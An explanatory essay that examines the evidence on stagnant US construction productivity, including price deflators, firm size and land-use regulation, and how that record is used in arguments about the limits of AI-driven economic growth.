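# Stagnant construction productivity as evidence about physical limits on AI-driven growth

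## Has US construction productivity really stagnated?

Construction made up about 4.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) and 5.2% of payroll jobs in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025). It is the usual example of an industry that stopped getting more efficient. By most statistics, an hour of construction work produces about as much building as it did in the mid-1960s, or somewhat less, while an hour of work in the economy as a whole produces roughly three times as much. Economists have debated this since at least the early 1980s, and it has recently become part of the debate about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect AI to raise economic growth far above any historical rate, which would require building factories, power plants and houses much faster. Sceptics reply that builders got computers, power tools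 and better machines over sixty years with little gain in productivity. Their argument depends on the productivity statistics, which have known faults.

Much of the recent work on the productivity measurements comes from Brian Potter, who spent 15 years as a structural engineer and managed an engineering team at Katerra, a construction startup. He now writes the newsletter Construction Physics and is a senior infrastructure fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

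Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, equipment as well as labour, so it does not rise merely because a firm buys a bigger crane. Output can mean total sales or value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus the materials and services it buys in. A builder who sells a house for $300,000 after paying $180,000 for lumber, windows and subcontractors has added $120,000. Because these amounts are in dollars, statisticians also need a deflator, a price index that converts spending into a quantity of output comparable across years. Most disputes about construction productivity are about deflators. If spending on new houses doubles while the price of an identical house also doubles, the country has built no more housing.

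### The sector as a whole

Potter's 2026 chapter *Trends in US Construction Productivity* finds that output per hour in construction was about the same in 2024 as in 1964, while output per hour in the economy tripled. Other estimates show declines. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, and up to about half below its 1960s peak. Total factor productivity also fell. Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30 from 1970 to 2024* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of a 30% fall, with construction productivity declining 0.6% a year since 1965 while productivity in the economy grew about 1.6% a year.

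The estimates range from flat to down by half, and a good part of the difference comes from the choice of price index. Potter (2025) notes in *Labor Productivity in Construction* that Goolsbee and Syverson used a government construction index that has risen much faster than the alternatives. Adjusting the same spending with a faster-rising index gives a lower figure for real output.

Goolsbee and Syverson tested whether the measured decline in construction productivity comes from the price index used to adjust output for inflation. Between 1950 and 1969, construction prices and general prices both rose about 2.4% a year. From 1970 on, construction prices rose 5.47% a year, while the GDP deflator, which covers the whole economy, rose 3.37%. When they used the GDP deflator for construction as well, the decline disappeared and the industry's productivity nearly kept pace with the rest of the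 economy. This doesn't show that the GDP deflator is the right one, because when an industry's productivity really does lag, its prices rise relative to others, and using the GDP deflator ignores that difference.

They then looked for other reasons that construction prices rose so fast. The prices of materials and other purchased inputs rose about as fast as other prices. Pay per worker grew 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the wider economy, while construction prices grew 2.1 points faster. Profit margins averaged 1.6% and barely widened. The remaining explanations are that builders needed more inputs for each unit of building, or that the price index has been wrong in the same direction since the late 1960s.

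An index can be inaccurate because it tracks the wrong prices. Potter points out that most construction indexes are input indexes, which track the price of labour and materials, rather than output indexes, which track the price of finished buildings. The index from the trade magazine Engineering News-Record, for instance, tracks the price of 200 hours of labour plus fixed quantities of steel, cement and lumber.

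Suppose a firm builds 20 garages in a year with 2,000 hours of labour at $50 an hour and $100,000 of materials. It sells them at cost for $200,000, or $10,000 each. Twenty years later, wages and material prices have both doubled. The firm uses the same hours and quantity of materials, but better methods let it build 25 garages. Its costs and sales are now both $400,000, or $16,000 a garage.

| Deflator | Price rise | Real output, in the first year's dollars | Measured gain in output per hour |
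|---|---|---|---|
| Output index (price of a garage) | 60% | $400,000 ÷ 1.6 = $250,000 | 25% |
| Input index (wages and materials) | 100% | $400,000 ÷ 2 = $200,000 | 0% |

The true gain is 25%, since the firm builds five more garages in the same hours. With the input index, the measured gain is zero however good the new methods are, because dividing spending by the price of inputs gives the quantity of inputs.

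This error looks small in the current official statistics, though. In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Federal Reserve Board economists Garcia and Molloy (2025) examined the deflators one at a time. Input indexes cover a bit less than a quarter of construction output, and Garcia and Molloy estimate that the resulting error lowers measured growth by 0.08 percentage points a year. Their estimate relies partly on assumptions because they had no access to two of the indexes.

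### Houses and single tasks

Counting buildings avoids the need for deflators. Goolsbee and Syverson divided the number of new single-family homes by the number of homebuilders' employees. The ratio averaged 2.63 homes per employee in the first five years after 1990 and 2.35 in the five years ending in 2020. But the average house grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020, and a bigger house is more output. Square footage per employee trended upward by about 0.5% a year.

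Potter's chapter reports a much larger increase in the same measure, nearly 50% between 1990 and 2020. A trend of 0.5% a year compounds to only about 16% over thirty years. The choice of years probably explains the difference, because homebuilding swings sharply with the housing market and 1990 was a poor year to start from. Even Potter's figure works out to less than 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% for the economy.

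The measure itself, square feet built per employee, is also questionable. A 2,480-square-foot house takes about 2,100 hours to build at modern rates, roughly one person's working year, yet the series implies that each employee builds 2.35 of them a year. The series must therefore leave out more than half the labour, mostly that of subcontractors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that plumbers, electricians and other subcontractors do not count towards the industry in which they end up working. If homebuilders hand more of the job to subcontractors, square feet per employee will rise with no gain in efficiency. When the Bureau's economists added subcontractors' hours to their own productivity measures, growth was usually lower, often by a lot.

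Labour hours per square foot are a better guide here. Potter takes the early figures from a 1969 government study, which found that 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. The modern figure, about 86.5 hours, comes from estimating guides, which are published handbooks of the labour, materials and cost that each construction task requires. Because the methods differ, a gap of a few hours means little. But an improvement as large as other industries achieved would have cut the figure to about 30 hours, a drop too large for the difference in method to hide. Garcia and Molloy also report that the average single-family home took longer to build in 2019 (7.0 months from start to completion) than in the mid-1980s (6.2 months).

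Estimating guides also give productivity figures for individual tasks, such as hanging drywall or laying brick. For his chapter, Potter compared 40 tasks in the 1985 and 2023 editions of RSMeans, the best-known American guide. Productivity had risen in 10 tasks, fallen in 10, and not changed in 20.

An older study reached a different result. Paul Goodrum and two colleagues compared 200 tasks in several guides for 1976 and 1998 and found that more had improved than worsened, with an average gain of 31%, or about 1.2% a year. This is the best evidence that some work on American building sites became more productive, and it deserves more weight than its age might suggest because its sample is five times the size of Potter's. The two studies cover different decades and different tasks, so both could be right.

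Even so, faster tasks may not make a whole house faster to build. Garcia and Molloy observe that the list of tasks changes over time. Slow new tasks can use up the time saved on old ones, and safety measures can add cost to tasks that otherwise stay the same. Comparing tasks can also understate productivity growth when the quality of the work improves. As Potter notes, a wall now has to resist stronger winds and earthquakes than a wall in the 1970s, so carpenters spend more hours per square foot installing extra metal ties and anchors.

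### Different buildings, better buildings

Sector-wide productivity figures combine different kinds of construction, so a shift in the mix can distort them. Building roads and dams takes more machinery and fewer workers per dollar of output than building houses. If workers move from roads and dams to houses, the sector's output per worker falls even if no crew has slowed down. Steven Allen studied the productivity slump of 1968 to 1978 and concluded that this shift, together with bad deflators for non-residential building, could account for it. Growth in renovation also lowers any measure that divides new homes by all residential workers, as a well-known series by Leonardo D'Amico and coauthors does. According to Potter, renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half.

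Productivity trends differ across the industries within construction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate measures for four of them, which together employ about an eighth of the sector's workforce. In industrial building, mostly factories, labour productivity rose by 45.7% in 2023 and another 16% in 2024. In highways it fell every year from 2021 to 2024. In housing it drifted down between 2007 and 2019 and has risen since. A 46% jump in one year is weak evidence of how fast people work, especially when hours exclude subcontractors, but the long-run gain in factory building is large enough that stagnation does not describe every part of the industry.

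Quality is harder to deal with than the mix. Statisticians deflate nearly half of all construction output with the Census Bureau's price index for new single-family homes. The Bureau estimates how the prices of new homes vary with size, bedrooms, bathrooms, garages and other recorded features, then calculates how much the price of a home with fixed features has risen. It does not record kitchen countertops, insulation or window quality. If builders switch from laminate countertops to granite and charge more, the increase counts as inflation, and measured real output is too low.

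Garcia and Molloy estimated in several ways how much unmeasured quality gains matter. They first priced eight standard houses in the 1987 and 2019 editions of RSMeans, holding fixed many of the details that the Census Bureau leaves out. Costs rose 3.2% a year on average, the same rate as the Census index, which suggests no hidden quality gain. Next, they found that homes built in the 2000s and 2010s use almost 25% less energy than homes of the same size built in the 1970s and 1980s. Over the life of the house, the savings are worth about 7% of the structure's value, or 0.23% a year over thirty years. They also found that homes with high quality grades from tax assessors sell for about 18% more than otherwise similar ones. Even if every new home had been low-grade in 1987 and high-grade in 2019, a much larger improvement than is plausible, the index would overstate price growth by about 0.5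 percentage points a year.

Their highest estimate is a statistical bound based on how much the measured rise in home values shrinks after accounting for size, bathrooms and the other recorded features. The bound assumes that all the unrecorded features together matter as much as all the recorded ones. On that assumption, poor adjustment for quality hides up to 0.8 percentage points of annual productivity growth in single-family building.

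Growth of 0.8% a year compounds to a factor of 1.008⁵⁰, or about 1.5, over fifty years, so productivity could have risen by half even though the measured line looks flat. That is still only half the level a tripling would reach, and it assumes growth at the 0.8% ceiling every year for two decades longer than the data cover.

The correction is smaller for the sector as a whole, because many non-residential deflators have less of the problem. Published labour productivity fell by 0.45% a year between 1987 and 2019. Adding back 0.50 points for quality and 0.08 for input prices gives growth of 0.13% a year. In the Garcia and Molloy paper's published figures, productivity over the same years grew by 1.2% a year in services, 1.3% in agriculture and 2.9% in durable manufacturing. Correcting the labour statistics is unlikely to close the gap, because the people they miss are often undocumented workers,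 and counting them would lower measured productivity. Many other countries report the same weakness, so a quirk of American price indexes is not a convincing explanation either.

The corrections make the size of any decline very uncertain. Garcia and Molloy's data begin in 1987, well after construction productivity had diverged from that of the rest of the economy. For the 1970s, the evidence is thinner and Allen's objections are strongest. As a rough exercise, suppose Garcia and Molloy's full correction of 0.58 percentage points a year applied to the longer series. Goolsbee and Syverson's 40% fall since 1970 would shrink to about 20%, the Goldman Sachs fall would nearly disappear, and Potter's flat line from 1964 to 2024 would become a gain of about 40%. Output per hour in the whole economy rose by about 200% over those sixty years.

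## Why has construction not become more productive?

Even a generous correction to the statistics leaves construction far behind the rest of the economy. Potter thinks the main cause is the nature of the work, because builders rarely find an improvement that doesn't add a cost somewhere else. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues offer the main rival explanation in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2023, reissued in April 2026 with the same main results). They blame land-use regulation, the local rules on what people may build and where. Both sides think builders work at too small a scale to get the benefits of mass production, but they disagree about whether the scale has to be small.

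### Sites, volumes and transport

Factories become efficient by repeating the same operations. Builders have trouble doing this because sites differ in size, slope, soil and utility connections, and because buildings in different regions have to withstand different winds, earthquakes and temperatures. Roughly 20,000 jurisdictions in the United States also issue building permits, and their rules differ, so a design approved in one town may need changes for the next.

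Construction volumes are also small. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones a year, while builders produce about 1 million single-family homes, by far the largest market for any type of building. In the unSILOed Podcast's *The Race to Efficiency & Why Construction Is Behind*, Potter explains that many other improvements have large fixed costs, so they depend on scale. A $50 million machine adds $50 to the cost of each of a million cars, but $25,000 to the cost of each of 2,000 houses.

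Large building parts are expensive to move, so no single factory can serve the whole market for a million homes. A factory mostly sells to places within about a day's drive, which is why the makers of mobile homes run dozens of plants around the country. Factory building also adds work, because the manufacturer has to divide the building into pieces small enough for a truck, strengthen them to survive the trip, and pay a crew to join them at the other end. So far, the savings inside the factory mostly haven't exceeded all of these costs.

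Materials make up about half the cost of building a house, and lumber, drywall and concrete already come from efficient, high-volume factories. This limits how cheap a house can get more than it limits how much a worker can build in an hour. It also affects labour productivity, because any labour-saving material has to compete with a very cheap one. Many builders would like to replace drywall, which is slow to install, but every alternative so far costs substantially more.

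Some people also blame buyers' tastes. In an online essay, Austin Vernon argues that post-war builders cut costs by 20–30% by building nearly identical houses, then lost this advantage when buyers wanted more variety. Potter finds little evidence for this, and D'Amico and colleagues reach the same conclusion from house prices. After accounting for age, size and neighbourhood, they find that homes from large developments sell for less than 2% below other homes. The discount should be larger if buyers strongly preferred unique homes.

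### Why builders avoid new methods

A typical project involves many subcontractors who may hardly coordinate with each other. They work from fairly sparse drawings and fill the gaps with informal standards and experience. Much of this knowledge is unwritten. For example, framers and electricians share an expectation of what the framer will usually leave inside a wall.

This saves a lot of design work as long as everyone builds in the usual way. A new wall system needs more detailed drawings and some training, and may cause trouble for trades that had no part in choosing it. Potter, quoted by the construction news site ConstructConnect, describes each task as having "a web of influence" over the rest of the project. Delays also spread, because many tasks can't start until another one ends. In *Construction is right-skewed and fat tailed*, the Toronto developer Brandon Donnelly summarises Potter's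 evidence that projects in US Navy data were about ten times as likely to run over budget as under it, and that some projects run over by enormous amounts.

Under these conditions, a builder can reasonably reject a method that usually works. Suppose a new wall panel saves $5,000 on each of nine houses, but leaks on the tenth and costs $60,000 to fix. The builder saves $45,000 and loses $60,000. If the builder normally earns a 5% margin, or $15,000 on a $300,000 house, that one repair costs as much as the profit on four houses. A very large builder could absorb the loss and learn how to stop the leaks, but a small one might go out of business before it learned how.

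Building codes also slow the adoption of new methods and materials. The code for most single-family homes specifies exactly how to build, whereas a performance-based code would set a target and let designers choose the method. Provisions for tall buildings with heavy timber frames took over a decade to enter the model code. States adopt that code on their own schedules, and some still use the 2012 version. Plumbers' unions have also lobbied against cheap plastic pipe because it is easier for people who aren't plumbers to install.

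Katerra, where Potter worked, tried to get around fragmentation by doing nearly everything itself. It made prefabricated parts and assembled them on site. Potter told the interview series Hyperlegible that the company wanted to become the Henry Ford of housing. According to Korn Ferry's *Trouble in Katteradise*, it started in 2015, raised $2 billion, and at one point had more than 700 projects in progress. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. Construction Dive reports that it sold its factory in Spokane, Washington, for $50 million. In a passage quoted in Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy*, Potter recalls that one of its problems was that architects preferred products they already knew.

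Katerra's bankruptcy alone is weak evidence about the construction industry, especially since the company also faced pandemic delays and changes of leadership. Jones and Glass, two academics at University College London, argue in *Why Katerra’s demise shouldn’t deter construction’s innovators* that its fall was predictable but doesn't mean construction can never industrialise. The many earlier companies that failed with similar plans are better evidence. While working at Katerra, Potter asked what would make its attempt different and never got a good answer.

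### Land-use rules and the end of the post-war boom

Most of the physical obstacles already existed in 1955, when soil varied from site to site and modules were as bulky as they are today. Yet D'Amico and colleagues find that homebuilding productivity once rose quickly. The number of homes built per construction worker was flat from 1900 to about 1940, rose steeply after World War II, and fell after 1970. During that rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars per autoworker. By 2022, each employee of a general building contractor accounted for 0.98 new homes a year, almost the same as the 0.96 in 1939. Cars per autoworker rose from 4.8 to about 25 over roughly the same period.

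Potter objects that this measure ignores the growth in house sizes and the shift of workers into renovation. D’Amico and colleagues accept both points but think they matter less. They estimate that the average new home grew from 1,500 square feet in 1975 to 2,500 in 2014, a factor of 1.67. They also estimate that renovation grew from 25% to 37% of residential construction spending between 1970 and 2024, so the share left for new homes fell from 75% to 63%, a factor of 1.19. Together, these adjustments roughly double the modern figure, and D’Amico and colleagues conclude that productivity would then be constant since 1970 at best. Potter's higher estimate for renovation, nearly half of spending, would turn that into a gain of about a fifth. Under either estimate, the steep fall mostly disappears, but the lack of growth still needs explaining.

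The boom is probably real, although one figure counts against it. The government study of labour hours per square foot implies an improvement of only 0.5% a year between 1962 and 1969, when homes per worker were supposedly soaring. Apartments may explain some of the difference, because the homes-per-worker series counts a small flat as a whole home. Construction prices are evidence for the boom, since they rose no faster than other prices between 1950 and 1969, as one would expect if builders' productivity was growing about as fast as everyone else's.

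Levitt & Sons was the most famous builder of the period. In 1947 it bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island, where it eventually built just over 17,000 houses. It divided the work into 26 steps and gave each to a separate team, which moved from one nearly identical house to the next. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day. A project this large avoids much of the variation that Potter describes, because the builder deals with one stretch of land and one set of local rules.

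D'Amico and colleagues argue that land-use rules then made such projects much harder to build. In their model, a project of *b* homes wins approval with probability (*m*/*b*)^ρ, where *m* is a size so small that approval is certain. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the rules are. If *m* is 1 and ρ is 0.5, a project of 25 homes has a 20% chance of approval and one of 100 homes has a 10% chance. Making the project four times as large only doubles the expected number of homes, from 5 to 10. Developers respond by proposing smaller projects.

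Firms could make up for smaller projects by running more of them at once, but a manager can oversee two sites with a hundred houses each more easily than a hundred sites with two houses each. The model includes this as a cost that rises with every additional project, so firms shrink along with their projects. Small firms then have less reason to invest in better methods, which lowers productivity across the industry. A technique that saves $1,000 a house is worth $5 million a year to a firm that builds 5,000 houses a year, but only $5,000 to a firm that builds five.

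Rules that make it expensive to enter an industry have a different effect in the model. They usually leave fewer, larger firms, which have more reason to invest. D'Amico and colleagues use this to explain how manufacturing could keep improving while facing more regulation.

One study tested whether homebuilding projects had shrunk by grouping nearby houses built in the same two-year period, using records from 167 counties with about half the US population. The largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new homes in 1950–51 and 24% in 2018–19. Scarce land probably isn't the reason, since projects around Atlanta, which has plenty of open land, are about as small as elsewhere. But the median project was a single house in every period. Regulation may explain the decline of giant developments, but not why most projects were small to begin with.

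The timing of changes in firm size roughly fits the explanation that land-use rules held back productivity. The share of general contractors' employees working in establishments with more than 20 people grew until 1972 and then fell. The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Patenting in construction fell well behind patenting in manufacturing after 1970, but construction's share of all US patents had been declining since 1909, long before modern land-use rules.

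### How much could larger firms improve productivity?

The paper's best-known estimate is that homes built per employee would rise by about 60% if construction had the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing. Construction firms with more than 500 employees build over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. If size caused the whole difference, the increase would be 119%. But efficient firms also tend to grow, so D'Amico and colleagues assume that size causes half the difference, which gives 59.5%. They have no direct evidence for choosing half, and if the true share is a tenth, the gain is 11.9%.

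Subcontracting also distorts this comparison if large builders hand off more of their work than small ones. D'Amico and colleagues partly address this by subtracting payments to subcontractors from revenue in a separate analysis of 107,000 construction firms. The relationship they find implies that a firm with 1,000 employees has a bit less than twice the revenue per employee of a firm with two employees. That advantage is still large but much smaller than the fourfold gap in homes. Even a 60% gain would leave construction well short of the tripling in the wider economy.

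The direct link between regulation and productivity is weaker still. The Wharton index uses survey data to measure how strict local land-use rules are. Across American cities, an increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco, is associated with about 5% lower revenue per construction employee. Comparing cities would miss a national effect, though. If strict rules discourage inventions that builders everywhere could use, they also lower productivity in cities with looser rules.

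State data are also hard to interpret. Goolsbee and Syverson found that states with more productive builders don't gain a larger share of US construction, and if anything lose share. In many industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones. Land-use rules could be preventing this in construction, but so could the high cost of shipping finished houses between states.

### Evidence from other countries

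Construction productivity growth has also weakened outside the United States, which suggests that American regulation is not the main problem. Potter compares countries using international productivity databases in *Stagnant Construction Productivity Is a Worldwide Problem*, an article in his newsletter. In most rich countries, construction productivity rose until about 1995 and then slowed, while in the United States the decline began earlier. Japan's construction productivity has been flat since the 1970s.

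Neither explanation fits this record well. Builders abroad also deal with varied sites and bulky parts, so the long improvement in most rich countries suggests that physical obstacles don't make growth impossible. But American zoning can't explain why builders in other countries slowed down in the 1990s. NAHB's *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026), from the homebuilders' trade association, summarises Goldman Sachs research which found that land-use rules gradually became stricter across major advanced economies over 50 years, most of all in the United States. That fits the earlier American decline, but gradual tightening does less to explain the slowdown abroad around 1995.

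Some of the slowdown abroad may have little to do with construction. *Trends of productivity growth in the construction industry*, a study of Europe, Japan and the United States from 1971 to 2005, found that labour productivity growth slowed across whole economies, except in the United Kingdom. The international figures are also rough. Vogl and Abdel-Wahab, in *Measuring the construction industry’s productivity performance*, warn that countries define the industry differently and use unreliable deflators. These problems matter most when comparing productivity levels between countries, but bad deflators can also distort trends.

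Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to US construction productivity growth since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. Tighter regulation has subtracted about 0.7 points, with approval delays doing the most harm. Together, the smaller gains from technology and the tighter regulation account for 0.9 to 1.2 points of the 2.2-point annual gap between construction and the wider economy, or about half. Peng thinks measurement errors explain another 0.7 points, at least since 1990. These are statistical associations, and a model like D'Amico and colleagues' implies that regulation causes some of the weakness in technology, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

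Goldman Sachs offers another possible reason for the boom and its end. Machines grew from 4% of construction costs in 1948 to 12% in 1968, then slipped to 10% in the 1970s and stayed there. Bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes may have given builders a large one-time gain. If so, productivity growth would have slowed around 1970 even without new land-use rules.

### Physical, organisational and legal causes

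The physical causes are varied sites, bulky parts and cheap materials that are hard to replace. They help explain why construction productivity has stagnated in so many countries, but they changed too little to explain the timing of the stagnation by themselves. The legal causes, mainly land-use rules and building codes, better fit the timing in the United States. But the spread of machines levelled off at almost the same time, so we can't separate their effects using national trends.

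Small firms, heavy subcontracting and the fear of overruns are organisational causes, which are the hardest to isolate because they may result from the other causes. A builder might stay small because the town won't approve a large project, or because every site is different and a small local firm handles that variety well. D’Amico and colleagues suggest following places over time as their rules change, to help separate these possibilities. If a city allowed much larger projects and its builders stayed small and no more productive, regulation would look much less important.

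Cost differences are the clearest evidence that physical limits aren't the only reason for stagnant productivity. Potter notes that New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, while similar tunnelling in Berlin cost $327 million. Geology is unlikely to explain a difference that large, and research on American transit projects points to poor management of contractors and high consulting fees. New York could save a great deal by copying Berlin, but only once, and Berlin's builders would still need new methods to improve further.

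## How is this record used against forecasts of rapid AI-driven growth?

Sceptics use construction's record against AI growth forecasts in three ways. Some argue that because computers didn't make building more productive, AI may not either. Others argue that construction is a bottleneck, a necessary sector whose slow improvement limits the output of the whole economy. A third argument is that the investment needed for fast growth would require builders to put up factories, power plants and data centres at many times today's rate. Each argument needs different evidence, and some forecasts are much more vulnerable to these arguments than others.

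### What the forecasts predict

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous annual peak by more than 30%. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. Their main reason is that firms can manufacture computers and robots, unlike human workers. If these machines do most human work, their output can pay for more machines, which raise output further.

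Some researchers think a shortage of buildings and equipment is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, but AI would help with the building.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written with Rose Hadshar about an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturers build with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

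Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates in more detail how fast industries could expand if they replaced their workers with robots and reinvested everything they made. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, Binder finds that physical output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

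Binder's forecast assumes that robots can do construction work, but not that construction becomes more efficient. It uses the production methods of 2017, so it already accounts for the long stagnation. A house that takes 2,000 hours of human labour could still take 2,000 hours when robots build it. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth much. Low productivity in the past is therefore a weak objection by itself. A critic has to show that robots can't do the work, or that something other than labour would hold it up.

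### The precedent of computers

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado (2023) points out that computers and the internet transformed office work while US productivity growth stayed dismal, apart from a brief spurt between 1995 and 2005. To see whether AI would be different, Dourado examines what holds back some of the largest industries.

Land-use policy is the main cause of high housing costs in big cities, and it depends on local politics and personal relationships. Dourado doesn't see how AI would change that, noting that the internet didn't even eliminate the nearly 6% commission that estate agents take on most home sales. Dourado is also sceptical of expensive construction robots and concludes that AI won't really affect housing, which is a large part of the economy. Energy has a similar problem, since anyone who wants to build a power plant or transmission line faces years of permitting,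 public opposition and lawsuits.

Dourado doesn't cite Potter or any figures for construction productivity. The argument is about obstacles to building, and it is strongest for AI that remains software. Computers sped up drawing and paperwork, but they didn't hang drywall or decide planning applications, and chatbots don't either. A robot that could hang drywall would be a different kind of technology, so the record of office computers is little evidence of how it would affect construction.

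The precedent is also less clear than it looks, because tighter regulation may have held construction back. Peng, writing for Goldman Sachs, estimates that it has offset most of what new technology added to the industry's productivity growth. If so, builders might benefit from AI too, as long as regulation doesn't keep getting tighter.

AI could make the rules harder to deal with, though. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI engineer Zhengdong Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams's warning that an opponent of a new development can use GPT-4 to produce a well-written 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer.

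A more recent version of the institutional argument is more favourable to AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. In their example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They think many sceptics end their analysis there instead of asking the useful question of how to make the trials faster.

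The same question applies to building permits. Local governments wrote the rules and could change them, and the chance of very rapid growth would give them a much stronger reason to do so than word processors did. It is hard to say whether they would, since high house prices have already given them a strong reason for decades.

### Slow sectors and the growth of the whole

Even if AI transforms most other industries, construction could still limit growth. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. Think-pieces can't substitute for buildings, so people spend a growing share of their income on buildings as writing gets cheaper.

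This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Industries with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive and take a growing share of spending, which slows overall growth. The effect helps explain why televisions became cheap in the United States while health care and education took up more of people's income. Ramani and Wang use construction as a simple example of an industry with slow productivity growth. Like Dourado, they don't cite Potter.

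Their theoretical support comes from a model of AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that includes the Baumol effect. Ramani and Wang quote the three economists as writing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." The economists apply this to research as well as ordinary production. If AI can read every paper but a person still has to run the experiment, the experiment limits how fast new ideas arrive. The model does allow explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

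The strength of a bottleneck depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one good can replace another. When it is below 1, a scarce good holds back the total. At 0.5 the formula is simple. Let *s* be the slow sector's initial share of the economy, *b* the multiple by which its output grows, and *g* the multiple for everything else. Output relative to today is then:

1 / ((1 − *s*)/*g* + *s*/*b*)

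*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains a model by Benjamin Jones that uses the same kind of average for research tasks. The intuition is that if AI takes over tasks that fill 90% of a worker's time, the worker can produce at most ten times as much, however fast the AI is.

The following numbers are an illustration, and none of these writers offers them as a forecast. Suppose the slow sector's output doesn't change (*b* = 1) and everything else grows 100-fold (*g* = 100). If the slow sector starts as half the economy, total output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2 times today's, which matches Ramani and Wang's example. But construction is only about 4.5% of US GDP, and with that share total output is 1/(0.00955 + 0.045), or about 18 times today's.

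An 18-fold increase is enough for about eleven years of growth at 30% a year, so construction's direct share of the economy limits growth only weakly. A stagnant third of the economy would be a strong limit, because total output could never more than triple, and growth at 30% would reach that point in about four years. Ramani and Wang note that housing, energy, transportation and health care make up over a third of US GDP, and regard these as the sectors that currently hold back growth. But most of that third isn't construction, so construction's record is weak evidence about how fast AI could improve hospitals or trucking.

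These results are very sensitive to the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if the slow sector's output stays fixed and everything else becomes unlimited, total output can rise by a factor of at most (1/*s*)^(σ/(1−σ)), where *s* is the slow sector's share and σ is the elasticity. The table applies their formula to the shares used above.

| Slow sector's initial share | Limit at elasticity 0.3 | Limit at elasticity 0.5 | Limit at elasticity 0.75 |
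|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (construction) | 3.8 times | 22 times | about 11,000 times |
| One third | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Neither figure measures how easily other goods can replace buildings, so construction could be anything from a serious limit on growth to almost no limit.

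The calculation also assumes that total construction output stays at today's level, which is probably its least realistic assumption. In the 18-fold example, construction would take more than 80% of all spending. With that much money available, many people would become builders. Even if productivity stayed flat, the industry could build more by using more hours of work and more machines.

Construction accounts for about 5% of US payroll jobs. If AI took over much of the work elsewhere and construction employment grew fivefold, to about a quarter of today's jobs, builders could produce five times as much with no gain in productivity. Setting *b* to 5 raises total output from 18 times today's level to 54 times. This expansion wouldn't be quick, because new builders would need training, equipment, land and permits.

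Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this kind of movement. They consider an economy in which AI can't cheaply automate a tenth of all tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5. If the amount of work on those tasks stayed fixed, output could rise at most 10-fold. They get 100-fold because labour and other inputs freed from the automated tasks move to the remaining tenth, giving it ten times as much of each input. A large slow sector can gain less this way, because if it already employs a third of all workers, moving everyone into it only triples its labour.

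They accept that bottlenecks could plausibly prevent explosive growth under less favourable assumptions. They think this could happen if a quarter of tasks could not be automated and the elasticity were about one third, in which case their formula would give only an eightfold increase. They also take seriously the possibility that physical work proves much harder to automate than office work. Even a 10,000-fold increase in output would average only about 12% a year if it were spread evenly over 80 years.

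Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth from similar ideas. They call essential tasks "weak links" because total output depends heavily on the scarcest ones. With their preferred elasticity, GDP would rise by only about 18% if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work, which they put at roughly a third of the economy. In their simulations, if automation follows its historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

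Weak links delay explosive growth in this model but don't necessarily prevent it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) likewise concludes that growth won't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including rewiring renovated buildings, but construction isn't among the industries they measure. They also estimated the past spread of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, so the exact dates don't deserve much weight.

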